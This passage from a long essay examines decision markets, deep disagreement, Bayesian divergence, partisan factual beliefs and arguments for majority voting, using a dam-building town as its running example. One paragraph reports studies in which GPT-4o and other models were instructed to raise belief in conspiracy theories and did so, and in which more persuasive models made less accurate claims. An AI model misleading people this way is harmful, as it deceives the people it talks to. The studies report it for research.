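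Public markets have a mixed record. Hanson helped design one for the Pentagon to estimate how US policies might affect the Middle East, but the government cancelled it in July 2003 after critics called it "terrorism futures". Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, lists recent scandals on commercial platforms, including suspected insider trading on military operations, manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. He recommends play money, which he says can work as well as real money, based on his own experiment. Hanson had thought it unlikely that people would do harm or corrupt a measurement to sway a policy market. The scandals make his confidence look somewhat premature, although they involve ordinary bets, which are easier to profit from than policy markets.

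Popularity doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a comparison of markets on the 2024 US elections in which the most visible platform, which also had the most money to trade against, was the least accurate.

### Whether conditional prices show causes

Even an honest and accurate market might not show what effect a decision would have. Suppose the council will build the dam only if its own hydrologists privately expect a drought. Traders who know this will predict low welfare if the dam goes ahead, because the decision to build would be a sign of drought, and so the dam will look harmful even if it would help.

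*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. In the 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight adds that letting the market make the decision does not remove the problem. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

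Coin A is slightly better, but if the truth about B may come out before the market closes, a trader will pay 90 cents for B. If B always lands heads, she makes 10 cents, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and she gets her money back. Dynomight also proves that if a market refunds bets whenever the price ends below some threshold, no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe, because what would have happened in the refunded cases never affects what anyone earns.

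The blogger Bolton Bailey ran the coin market for real and revealed the truth about B a day before the close. Before the reveal, traders did bid B far above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts this but points out that the prices were correct at the close, when the decision was made. He thinks the bias arises only if traders set the price, then new information arrives, and then somebody decides. Dynomight had also described a version with a random closing day, in which prices can mislead right up to the decision. Hanson would hold a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

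His other remedies are to announce the moment of decision clearly and to let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests rejecting about 5% of approved policies at random. This would give a sound estimate of outcomes without a policy, though he admits that the estimate with it could still be off. On balance, Hanson has shown how to avoid the worst cases, but a town would have to follow his timetable closely. Dynomight would also use these markets, as one more piece of evidence to treat with suspicion.

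Traders can also have a reason to cause a bad decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can gain by getting the worse option chosen. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success and trades at 78 cents, while plan B has a 60% chance and trades at 40. She can make little money on A, so she buys B. If she can then sell A until it is cheaper than B, the group picks B, the exchange cancels her sales of A, and she keeps her profit on B. Other traders may stop her, but only if they know what she knows.

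### Trials up to 2026

No country has tried futarchy. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, have offered a modest version of the advice it relies on since 1996. Their prices that year implied that the Republicans would have won more votes with a candidate other than Bob Dole. Most of the recent trials of futarchy have taken place in DAOs, online organisations that manage shared funds through software and usually let members vote in proportion to the tokens they own.

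The most informative trial took place at Optimism, a group of blockchain networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes how a play-money market and the organisation's usual Grants Council each picked five projects in 2025 to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens each. The goal was to increase the money that users deposit on the networks. After about three months, deposits had grown more at the market's picks than at the council's, according to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*. One of the market's picks accounted for the difference, and the council had ranked that project just below its cut-off.

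A critic in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a thread on Optimism's forum, complained that a forecast had missed the actual gain of about $30 million by an order of magnitude. The critic also argued that deposits were a poor measure of success, since the council had marked some projects down for using their grants inefficiently. With five projects on each side and one outlier, the trial can't show that markets choose better, though it does illustrate how quickly people start to dispute the measure, even in an organisation with a fairly narrow purpose.

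*Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 report from the crypto investment firm Galaxy, counts 22 DAOs in which decision markets govern $50.5 million. Many such markets estimate whether a proposal would raise the price of the organisation's token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push up the "pass" price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may set the terms of a market and the values built into it. These reviewers and designers are in effect agenda setters. Their job is easier than a town council's would be, because token holders mostly want the price to go up, whereas farmers, hotel owners and ratepayers would first have to agree on what to measure.

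## Deep disagreement and how common it is

Experts, votes on the premises and betting markets can settle a factual question only for people who accept the answer. The farmers and hotel owners in the dam example have the same rainfall records, yet they make opposite forecasts, and each group is 90% sure of its own. Suppose the farmers trust only the old men who have worked the valley all their lives, and the hotel owners trust only a university's climate model. Further forecasts from either source won't persuade the group that distrusts it.

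The two sides have a deep disagreement, meaning that they also disagree about the basic principles or sources they would use to settle it. Philosophers have argued for forty years about whether reasoning can end such disputes. Surveys have begun to show how common these disputes might be, though only indirectly.

### Fogelin's argument

The term comes from Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, a short paper on what logic teachers can hope to achieve. Fogelin begins with an everyday argument. A driver explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last, and his companion objects that the ice cream will melt. The objection can settle the matter because both of them know the local roads and prefer their ice cream frozen. They also need shared ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples can look it up in the record book,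 and if one of them asks why anybody should trust record books, the other will probably give up on him. (Official election results have the same standing until a large group of voters stops accepting them.)

Fogelin's argument is roughly that arguing with someone means offering grounds that they accept, or would accept if they were being fair. Those grounds can persuade them only if both sides share a background of beliefs and procedures. This shared background is missing when the dispute comes from a clash between the background principles themselves, so deep disagreements "undercut the conditions essential to arguing". Fogelin means this to be a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that arguments seldom persuade anyone. He thinks the two sides can go on exchanging reasons, but that there is no longer any point in doing so.

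One of Fogelin's examples of deep disagreement is racial quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that prejudice fell on people as members of a group, so the group has a claim to redress. The two sides may agree on all the history and statistics. But one assumes that only individuals can have moral claims and the other that groups can have them too, and Fogelin sees no way to decide between these assumptions.

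Fogelin doubts that it would help to bring the hidden principles into the open and argue about them, because each one belongs to "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions", along with models and habits of thought. Someone who believes that a fetus has a soul usually believes it as part of a religious tradition, and can't easily question that belief without questioning the others.

The philosopher Wright distinguishes two claims in Fogelin's paper. The modest claim is that argument cannot resolve some disputes, and the radical one is that no rational means can. Fogelin makes a better case for the modest claim. People revise basic convictions after living among those who don't share them or after seeing a trusted source get things badly wrong, and it would be odd to call all of this irrational.

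Fogelin did not say that deep disagreements were common. He thought someone could hold beliefs that seem perfectly mad to his neighbours, such as that saving natural resources is impious because the second coming is near, and still be an expert on short-term leases.

### Disputes that only look deep

Many stubborn disputes have more ordinary causes. Each of those in the table could arise in the dam town.

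| Kind of dispute | Example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A farmer has never seen the rainfall records | Showing him the records |
| Verbal dispute | One resident calls a decade dry if the river is low, another if crops fail | Agreeing on a definition |
| Stubbornness | A hotel owner trusts the climate model on everything except the forecast he dislikes | Holding him to his own standards |
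| Conflict of interests | Everyone accepts the forecast, but some would gain from the dam and others would lose | A bargain or a vote |
| Deep disagreement | The two sides trust different sources and reject each other's reasons for doing so | No test that both accept |

Stubbornness is the easiest thing to mistake for deep disagreement. Fogelin points out that calling a man pig-headed means accusing him of ignoring reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake. The accusation therefore presupposes that he and his critic share standards.

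Conflicts of values are harder to classify. Some philosophers reserve the term "deep disagreement" for disputes about how to find out the truth. In *Deep disagreements and political polarization*, de Ridder (2021) also includes disputes about fairly fundamental moral principles, as Fogelin's own examples require. On this view, a farmer and a hotel owner who want different things from a reservoir have an ordinary conflict of interests. But if they disagree about whether the interests of future residents count at all, and share no principle they can appeal to, their disagreement is deep.

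De Ridder adds that the disagreement must survive "full disclosure", meaning that each side has heard the other's principles and reasons. This rules out people who would change their minds once someone explained the scientific method to them. He also treats depth as a matter of degree. Two people who trust different experts may still agree on what makes an expert trustworthy, and then they can check which expert qualifies. A dispute about the same subject can be deep for one pair of people and shallow for another. Two people arguing about immigration may disagree only about its effect on wages, while two others disagree about whether nations matter morally.

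### Whether democracy loses its common ground

De Ridder argues that deep disagreement threatens democracy. Defenders of democracy often claim that citizens correct one another's errors by exchanging reasons, but this works only if they recognise each other's reasons as reasons. People with different basic principles often can't, so each comes to see the other as irrational or immoral as well as mistaken. They stop listening, spend more time with people who agree with them, and grow more confident, which makes each side look even less reasonable to the other.

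The philosopher Michael Lynch, quoted in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict* (Almagro 2024), argues that people can't decide what to do about the facts if they disagree about what the facts are, and can't agree on the facts if they disagree about which methods are reliable. The first claim is too strong, because farmers and hotel owners with opposite forecasts did agree, if spuriously, to build a dam. But without shared facts, it is harder for people to notice that a policy is a mistake, or to agree afterwards that it has failed.

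Almagro doubts that deep disagreements are especially fruitless. He gives the examples of Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church, and Derek Black, who left the white nationalist movement, both after long discussions with friends who held opposing views. He adds that people are still working out their standards when they argue, partly by judging particular cases, and that friction with others helps them notice inconsistencies. If people with different backgrounds could hardly reason together, successful conversations between cultures would be rare, and he thinks they plainly aren't.

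The two converts show that such a change is possible, but Almagro accepts that they don't show it is likely. It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the friendships. Fogelin could answer that being won over by friends is what he meant by persuasion.

Almagro himself attributes bitter politics to what he calls deep conflict, in which each side has a story about "us" and "them" that blames the other for its troubles, and is inclined to reject whatever the other says. Such a conflict can attach to any dispute, including a shallow one. The distinction matters in practice. Hotel owners who reject a forecast because a farmer brought it might accept the same forecast from another hotel owner, but if they distrust its methods, it won't matter who presents it.

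Some of de Ridder's evidence fits Almagro's explanation better than his own. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were good at maths tended to interpret figures about a skin cream correctly. When the researchers presented the same mathematical problem as a test of gun control, people's politics predicted their answers better than their ability did. Both sides accepted arithmetic but misapplied it when they disliked the result. Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked more than 1,000 Americans to choose between applicants for a scholarship. Democrats picked the Democrat about 80% of the time and Republicans the Republican about 70%, often passing over someone with better grades. Presumably both sides agreed on which grades were better. De Ridder himself says that deep disagreement is neither the only cause of polarization nor necessarily the main one.

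### Agreeing to suspend judgment

The philosopher Richard Feldman proposed another resolution in 2005. If the evidence favours neither side, both should suspend judgment, which ends their disagreement. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, replies that this consensus is thin, because the two people no longer disagree but haven't settled the issue. She reserves the term "substantial resolution" for cases in which they come to share beliefs on the points that matter, which gives them something to act on.

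In the dam example, suppose the farmers and hotel owners both suspend judgment by accepting a 50% chance of dry decades. The dam then loses the vote, as it would under any shared forecast. If they instead agree only on a wide range of probabilities, they no longer disagree about the weather, but they can still make the mistake of approving the dam.

Henderson also reads Fogelin more mildly than many of his critics do. On her reading, he may mean only that argument gets harder as people have less in common, until it stops working in practice, not that it becomes impossible in principle. That leaves room for methods that need less common ground. Dana Phillips suggests that people can argue productively without shared beliefs if they accept the same rules for arguing. Andrew Lugg points out that people can also show opponents a hidden weakness in their opponents' own view. The farmers, for instance,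 might check how often the old men have been right.

### How the same evidence can divide reasonable people

Two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two residents both start with a 50% chance of dry decades, and a research institute forecasts that they will be dry. The first resident thinks the institute is right 90% of the time, so she moves to 90%. The second thinks it is right only 20% of the time, perhaps because he believes a construction firm pays it to mislead people, so he moves to 20%. Both have correctly applied Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. A second, independent forecast of dry decades would move her to about 99% and him to about 6%.

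People's trust in a source can depend on what they already believe. Suppose a farmer and a hotel owner have never heard of the institute. Each thinks it is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). The institute forecasts wet decades.

| | Farmer | Hotel owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dry decades, before the forecast | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of dry decades, after it | 79% | 5% |
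| Chance that the institute is good, before the forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the institute is good, after it | 26% | 62% |

The farmer was fairly sure the decades would be dry, so a forecast of wet ones makes the institute look unreliable to him. The same forecast makes it look reliable to the hotel owner. They began with the same opinion of the institute and now disagree about that too, though neither is biased or dishonest. After enough forecasts of this kind, an ordinary disagreement might look like a deep one.

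Evidence can change the result of a vote without bringing people to agreement. The farmers want the dam only if the chance of dry decades is above 83.3%, and the forecast has lowered this farmer's estimate to 79%. If the other farmers reason as he does, the dam loses by two to one, although farmers and hotel owners still disagree strongly about the weather.

#### What Aumann proved

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, two people cannot "agree to disagree". His theorem requires that:

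- They start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities for everything relevant before either of them receives any private information.
- They revise those probabilities by Bayes's rule.
- Their current probabilities for the event in question are common knowledge. Each knows the other's, knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Their current probabilities must then be equal, even if they have different evidence and never share it. In the simple case of the urn, the two people worked out each other's draws just by hearing each other's conclusions.

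The residents who moved to 90% and 20% don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its first condition: they had the same prior for the weather but different priors for the institute's accuracy. Some economists hold that rational people should differ only because they have different information, which would make the first condition a requirement of rationality. But Bayes's rule covers only how to revise a prior, not which prior to start with. The theorem therefore gives people who know they disagree a reason to ask which condition has failed, but it doesn't show that any of them is irrational.

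Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when the condition that fails is trust. *Introduction* (Bondy and Godden, 2021) surveys a collection in which Jonathan Matheson argues that equally capable people should give each other's opinions equal weight even in a deep disagreement. Klemens Kappel argues that people in a deep disagreement need not adjust their opinions at all. The usual reason to adjust is that the other person's view may be a sign of one's own mistake, and Kappel argues that the nature of deep disagreement undermines this reason.

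#### When more evidence doesn't help

If people know how reliable a source is, enough evidence from it will outweigh almost any difference in their initial beliefs. Suppose everyone knows that each report is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and that 60 of 100 reports say "dry". The margin of 20 reports multiplies the odds of dry decades by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so even someone who initially gave dry decades a 10% chance would now give them more than 99%.

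The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that this convergence can fail when people are unsure how to interpret a source. Suppose the reports continue forever and 70% of them are "dry". Everyone eventually learns that figure, but it could reflect either dry decades or an institute that tends to report "dry" whatever the weather. If the residents think a figure of 70% is three times as likely in dry decades as in wet ones, all the reports together only triple the odds of dry decades. A farmer who started at 90% ends at 96%, and a hotel owner who started at 10% ends at 25%. More reports from the same institute can't narrow this gap, because they only confirm the 70%.

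If the two residents also interpret the figure differently, they can end up disagreeing even if they started with the same beliefs. Acemoglu and his colleagues proved that even people who are nearly sure how a source works can fail to converge, if the probability they give to surprises falls slowly enough as the surprises get larger. A source that publishes its past forecasts and lets others check them gives people a way to reduce their uncertainty about it, which another forecast alone does not.

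### What people say about the facts

*Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts* (Shearer, 2025) reports that 80% of 9,482 American adults surveyed in March 2025 said the two parties' voters cannot agree on basic facts as well as on policies. The figure was 81% when Pew Research Center asked a similar question about Trump and Clinton supporters in 2016. Among those who saw a factual divide, 67% said a major reason was that the two sides interpret the same information differently, and 53% said it was that they get different information.

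This measures perceived disagreement, which may be greater than actual disagreement, so it can't show how far apart the two sides are. Lynch thinks the perception does much of the same harm as actual disagreement, since people who believe they share no facts with their opponents won't bother to reason with them.

Democrats and Republicans answer some direct questions about facts differently, sometimes by a wide margin. *Political polarization over factual beliefs* reports that 84% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans accept that human activity causes climate change. In a 2010 poll, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was born abroad. These gaps may overstate how much the parties' beliefs differ, because people lose nothing by giving a false answer in a survey, and some may answer to show support for their side.

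#### Paying for the truth

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this by offering money for correct answers. Their first experiment, in 2008, asked about matters such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. Half the participants got an extra entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate for each correct answer. On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, this incentive reduced the gap between the 419 Democrats and Republicans by about 55%, from 11.8% of the response scale to 5.3%.

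Paying for correct answers has little effect on people who don't know them. A Democrat with no idea whether unemployment rose loses nothing by giving the answer that makes her party look good. So in a second experiment, in 2012, the researchers paid some participants between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer, and paid others both for correct answers and, at a lower rate, for admitting they didn't know. Paying only for correct answers cut the partisan gap by about 60%. Also paying for "don't know" cut it by about 80%, which suggests that many partisan answers came from people who knew they were guessing.

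Later research has found smaller effects. In 44 American studies, researchers used payments, appeals to honesty or other methods to discourage insincere answers. The average gap between the parties' answers was about 19% of the response scale without these methods and 14% with them. Payments worked best, reducing the gap by about a third. Some of the other methods may be too weak to remove all the insincerity, so insincerity could account for more of the gap than these methods removed.

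Even a gap of 19% is less dramatic than it may sound. Researchers mostly chose these questions because they expected partisan bias, and the two parties' average answers still tended to rise and fall together across the 242 questions, with a correlation of 0.81 before any treatment. These are averages, though, so a gap of 19% could mean that nearly everyone differs slightly from the other party, or that most people agree and a minority on each side believes the opposite.

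#### Guesses and firm beliefs

Question wording can also produce a partisan gap. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) put nine questions on subjects such as Obama's birthplace, vaccines and voter fraud to 1,253 people recruited online in 2017. In the version closest to a typical commercial poll, people were 35 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer if it suited their party. When the survey offered "don't know" and discouraged guessing, the gap fell to about 21 points.

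Another group rated each statement from 0, "definitely false", to 10, "definitely true", and the researchers counted an answer as knowledge only if it was correct and fully confident. The gap fell to about 10 points. The drop comes partly from the strict scoring, because a gap must shrink if hardly anyone passes. In a second experiment, almost nobody in either party counted as knowing the answer to three of the four questions under this kind of scoring. The scoring also treats people who are certain of a falsehood the same as people who have no idea. Shen and colleagues make a good case that polls exaggerate how much people know, but their measure doesn't show how many people hold firm and opposite beliefs, which matters most for deep disagreement.

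A Republican who does not know what happened to unemployment under a Democratic president may infer that it rose. If he makes that inference only because a pollster asked, the survey exaggerates the division. But he may make the same inference when he votes, and a vote based on a guess counts as much as one based on knowledge. Researchers have not settled how much of the insincerity in survey answers is deliberate cheering and how much is this kind of inference. At least some of it is cheering. When Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Trump's inaugurations, about 15% of Republicans picked the obviously smaller crowd as the larger, compared with 4% of Democrats.

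Partisan cheering and ignorance do not explain all of the gap. A study by Matthew Graham, reported by Dolan (2025) in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, suggests that partisans' different views of the economy after Trump's return to the presidency may have been sincere. *More accurate, but no less polarized* compared American government officials with the public and found that the officials knew more but were just as divided about the facts.

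### What corrections change

If people's political views differ because they believe different facts, correcting those beliefs should bring their views closer together. Rekker (2024), in *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,253 Americans, covering income differences, immigration, climate change and defence spending. On every issue except immigration, Democrats and Republicans were at least as divided about the present facts as about their ideals for the future. Accurate information brought some of those ideals closer together, but it did not reduce the parties' disagreement about the direction policy should take.

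This could happen innocently. Suppose a woman thinks defence takes 10% of the budget and wants it to take 8%. She learns that the true figure is 13% and decides that 11% would be about right. The correction has changed her belief and her ideal, but she still wants a cut. People may know whether they want more or less of something without having a firm view of how much, and then a corrected number gives them little reason to switch sides. Their policy views may also have depended on facts other than the ones in the experiment.

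Showing people a single corrected figure is a fairly weak test because it can't address their objections, as an AI model can in conversation. In early 2026, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version gave similar results. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

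In larger experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive on political issues also made their claims less accurate. These trials show that people's beliefs can shift in either direction when a model answers their particular doubts. They provide less evidence about deep disagreement, because someone who distrusts the model or the company behind it has the same reason to discount its claims as the resident who thought the institute was right 20% of the time had to discount the institute's.

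### What the surveys leave out

Most of these surveys ask questions with an answer on record, such as whether unemployment rose or where a president was born. Researchers have good reason to ask them, because they can't grade an answer or pay for a correct one unless they know what is correct. But a voter usually needs to know what a policy would cause. Two people can agree on last year's inflation rate and still disagree about whether a tariff would raise inflation.

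A few studies have paid people for accurate predictions, which works without an existing record of the answer if the researchers can wait for the outcome. It works less well for the effects of a policy because, as in conditional betting markets, nobody can collect on a forecast about a dam that the town rejects. Disagreement about the effects of policies could therefore be narrower or much wider than disagreement about past unemployment, and the 19% figure doesn't show which.

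The standard questions also measure what people believe but not how they would settle the matter. The gap between two people's answers therefore doesn't show how deep their disagreement is. They may be 50 points apart and only need to look at the same table, or 10 points apart and reject each other's sources entirely. To find deep disagreement, researchers would have to ask people what they expect a policy to do, how sure they are, whom they trust on the subject and what would change their minds. Even a heated argument between a farmer and a hotel owner is an ordinary disagreement if they both accept that a particular run of wet years would be enough for the farmer to give up his forecast.

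## The case for voting when disagreement runs deep

The farmers and hotel owners may never agree on which forecast to trust, but the town can't avoid deciding about the dam, because putting off the decision means going without a dam. Several political theorists defend voting in situations like this. They argue that people can have good reason to accept a result they still think is wrong. They don't claim that the majority is likely to be right.

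Telling the losers that majorities are reliable wouldn't help much. Waldron points out in *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?* (2014) that in a bitter dispute, the losers don't believe the winners are competent enough for Condorcet's jury theorem to apply. An opponent of abortion who thinks liberal judges nearly always get the question wrong won't trust five of them any more than she trusts one.

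### An equal say

Suppose a ratepayer who voted against the dam asks why she should pay for it. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, imagines a citizen like her who complains that other people made the decision and that the views of those who agreed with her didn't count for more. In a town referendum, one can answer that she had a vote too, and that giving her side more weight would have given everyone else less. Majority rule gives each person the greatest say compatible with an equal say for the others. That gives her a reason to pay her share even if she still dislikes the dam, which leaves the town 5 worse off. She can obey while campaigning to have it pulled down.

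The argument has three premises:

- People who disagree still need a common decision.
- Each of them has an equal claim to a say in it.
- Majority rule is the best way to respect that claim.

Waldron's "circumstances of politics" are the need for a common decision and disagreement about what it should be. *The Circumstances of Politics* argues that focusing too much on disagreement hides how fragile a shared political life is. If a region would rather secede, a vote of the whole country can't settle whether the region ought to be bound by such votes.

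In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) denies that majority rule follows from disagreement. He thinks the mere fact that citizens disagree does not show that government must be neutral between them. A town could respect all its residents equally and still require a two-thirds vote before it floods a valley.

Another alternative to majority rule is a lottery, in which everyone votes and an official draws one ballot at random to decide the result. Each voter has an equal chance of being decisive. Waldron replies that majority rule gives each vote more weight. With 101 voters, if the other 100 are each equally likely to vote either way, a voter who switches sides changes the result about 8% of the time under majority rule and 1% under the lottery. But if 67 of the others always vote against her, her vote never affects the result under majority rule but still decides it 1% of the time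 under the lottery.

### Waiting for another turn

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), Przeworski defends elections as a way to settle conflicts without bloodshed, an argument that doesn't rely on respect. He begins by supposing that a coin toss decides who governs. The losers could rebel, but they will obey if they have a good enough chance of governing later. The winners will hold the next toss if refusing would start a fight they would rather avoid.

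An invented example shows how little hope this can require. Suppose that in each term the governing party takes 0.8 of the benefits of government and the other party gets 0.2. Both parties value each term at 90% of the one before, so all the benefits from now on are worth 10. A rebellion has an even chance of winning all the benefits for good, but does the rebels harm worth 2, so its expected value to them is 5 − 2 = 3.

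| Chance that the party out of office wins each election | Value of obeying, to the losers | Value of rebelling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 3 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 3 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 3 |

In this example, the losers obey if their chance at each election is above about 3%.

The parties could also avoid fighting by agreeing on a permanent division of the benefits. Przeworski answers that no agreement can cover every issue that might come up, and that a party with lasting control over the remaining issues could use that control to weaken its rival. The danger is smaller when the parties take turns in power.

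Przeworski thinks votes have one advantage over coin tosses: they show each side how many people might resist it. Waldron calls this argument "threadbare", and Przeworski accepts that a head count is a poor guide to who would win a war once professionals do the fighting. Przeworski also denies that taking part in a vote creates a duty to obey, and says he knows of no evidence that it makes people more compliant. The ratepayer therefore gets a moral reason from Waldron and a prudential one from Przeworski.

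The historical record gives the prudential argument some support. In Przeworski's data, democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. Turnover may partly be a result of stability rather than a cause, since a government that is dismantling democracy also stops losing elections. Income mattered far more. Democracies with income per person below $1,000, in 1985 prices, lasted about eight years on average, and none had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, at $6,055.

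### Removing bad rulers

William Riker thought "the will of the people" was an incoherent idea, but he still favoured elections. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended*, explains that Riker wanted elections only so that voters could remove officials who do badly, because the threat of removal discourages oppression and waste. The blogger DBx (2021), in *Quotation of the Day*, reprints Riker's description of this power as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

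Gerry Mackie objects that if election results are as arbitrary as Riker claimed, politicians have no reason to behave. Dowding replies that "arbitrary" doesn't mean random in Riker's argument, and that the threat of losing office works as long as good officials are somewhat more likely to keep their jobs than bad ones. Suppose a mayor has a 60% chance of re-election if she is honest and a 50% chance if she is corrupt, and she values another term at 100. Honesty raises the expected value of re-election by 10, so she refuses a bribe of 8 but takes one of 20.

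Disputed facts can shrink that 10-point gap. If the mayor's supporters always believe the town is thriving and her opponents always believe it is collapsing, her conduct hardly affects her chances. Poor options can shrink it too, because voters may keep a corrupt mayor if the challenger looks worse. Riker's defence is also about choosing officials, so it doesn't directly support a referendum on a dam, which removes nobody from office.

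Verret-Hamelin (2020), in *Elections. Nothing More, Nothing Less*, reports that Przeworski is similarly modest about elections in his later work, arguing that they give citizens imperfect control over rulers and can't cancel the political effects of inequality. For example, a rich hotel owner has only one vote but can also pay for a campaign.

### Keeping conflict in the open

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks democracy should not aim for agreement. She and Ernesto Laclau argued in the 1980s that the search for consensus suppresses dissenting opinions and hides unequal power. Her position is called agonism, after the Greek word for a contest. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight for their views, rather than as enemies to destroy. She also wants elections to offer a real choice between them.

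The dam illustrates Mouffe's worry. If the mayor announced that two thirds of the town had "come together" behind it, the announcement would hide both the ratepayers' objections and the supporters' opposite forecasts. Mouffe would also be unhappy with the two parties proposing the same 15% tax rate, because nobody on the ballot represents the voter who wants 30%.

Agonism still requires a thin consensus. Adversaries have to agree on some rules, and Mouffe accepts that they need a shared commitment to liberty and equality, even if they interpret it differently. They also need a procedure for reaching decisions, because keeping a conflict visible doesn't settle it. A sharper contest could make people even quicker to reject whatever their opponents say.

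### Losers who never win

Losing a vote is not in itself oppression. Waldron distinguishes the people who voted on the losing side from the people whose rights were at stake. On abortion, these groups overlap only partly, because many men support abortion rights and many women oppose them. The danger of oppression is greatest when the groups coincide, as when white legislators outvote black ones to preserve white privilege.

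The ratepayers voted against the dam and have to pay for it, so in their case the groups do coincide. One such loss may not matter much. But if the farmers and hotel owners also outvoted them on roads, schools and taxes, the ratepayers would resemble what a 1938 US Supreme Court opinion called a "discrete and insular" minority. Waldron takes the phrase to mean a group that shares too few interests with others to build coalitions.

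He accepts that his argument fails in such cases, because it depends on democratic institutions that work reasonably well and on most people caring about other people's rights. But he doesn't conclude that judges should take over, since they may share the majority's prejudices and also settle their disagreements by voting.

In Przeworski's model, a permanent minority threatens peace only if it can fight. With the numbers above, it would obey without any hope of office if it were guaranteed a share of more than 0.3 per term. But if its chance of winning a war were only 10%, rebellion would be worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it would obey even if it got nothing. Elections could then settle every dispute peacefully and still fail the same people each time.

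### Decisions that nobody can undo

Waldron suggests that majority decisions may be valuable because they are final enough to act on but still open to reversal. This is true of a tax but much less true of a dam that floods a village, because winning the next election won't bring the village back. The residents may still hope for compensation or for victories on other issues, but the chance to win a later vote helps them less than it helps someone who lost a vote on parking charges.

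Requiring a two-thirds vote for irreversible changes would protect the village if the fallback is reversible. But if a disease is killing the town's forest, doing nothing is as final as cutting the trees down, and a two-thirds rule lets a minority impose that outcome. A second vote after a delay treats the two sides more evenly, provided the delay does little harm.

Some choices are unsuitable for a vote because every option means sacrificing somebody. Waldron writes in a footnote that Ronald Dworkin convinced him of this with the example of an overcrowded lifeboat. The passengers shouldn't vote on whom to throw overboard, though he thinks they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or choosing the oldest. The distinction is weak in the second case, because everyone can see who is oldest and a vote for that rule picks the victim almost as surely as a vote by name.

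A town that must flood one of two districts has the same problem. The larger district can always outvote the smaller one, and counting every vote equally does little for those who lose their homes. Drawing lots would share the risk. The town could also share part of the risk by agreeing, before anyone knows which district will flood, that the dry district must pay to rebuild the other.

### Agreeing on who won

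These defences require voters to agree about the count, though not about the weather. If the ratepayer thinks the majority voted the other way, she can't accept a decision on the grounds that a majority made it. In the model, losers who believe that their opponents will rig every election put their own chance of winning at zero. Obeying is then worth 2 to them instead of 4.7, even if they are wrong about the rigging.

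A vote count is easier to check than a forecast, since both sides can watch it and ask for a recount. But that helps only if people trust the observers and the courts. After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, many Republicans told pollsters that fraud had decided it. Some of them might have said so to support their party rather than because they believed it, as people do on other factual questions.

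Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested this with four online surveys between November 2020 and September 2021, with 13,897 completed responses in all. They asked some participants to set their feelings aside and answer honestly. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. For half of this group, the list included an extra statement, that Joe Biden won only because of fraud. The difference between the two halves' average counts showed how many people agreed with that statement without revealing any individual's answer. They also offered bets on two predictions by Trump's supporters, that he would keep the presidency in January 2021 and that he would regain it by the end of that August. Participants chose which outcome would win them $100 or $500 if their ticket was drawn.

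| Test | Republicans' answers to the ordinary question | Republicans' answers under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Request for honesty (average belief in fraud, from 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| List of statements (Biden won only by fraud) | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Bet in November 2020 (Trump will keep the presidency) | 26.6% | 20.9% |
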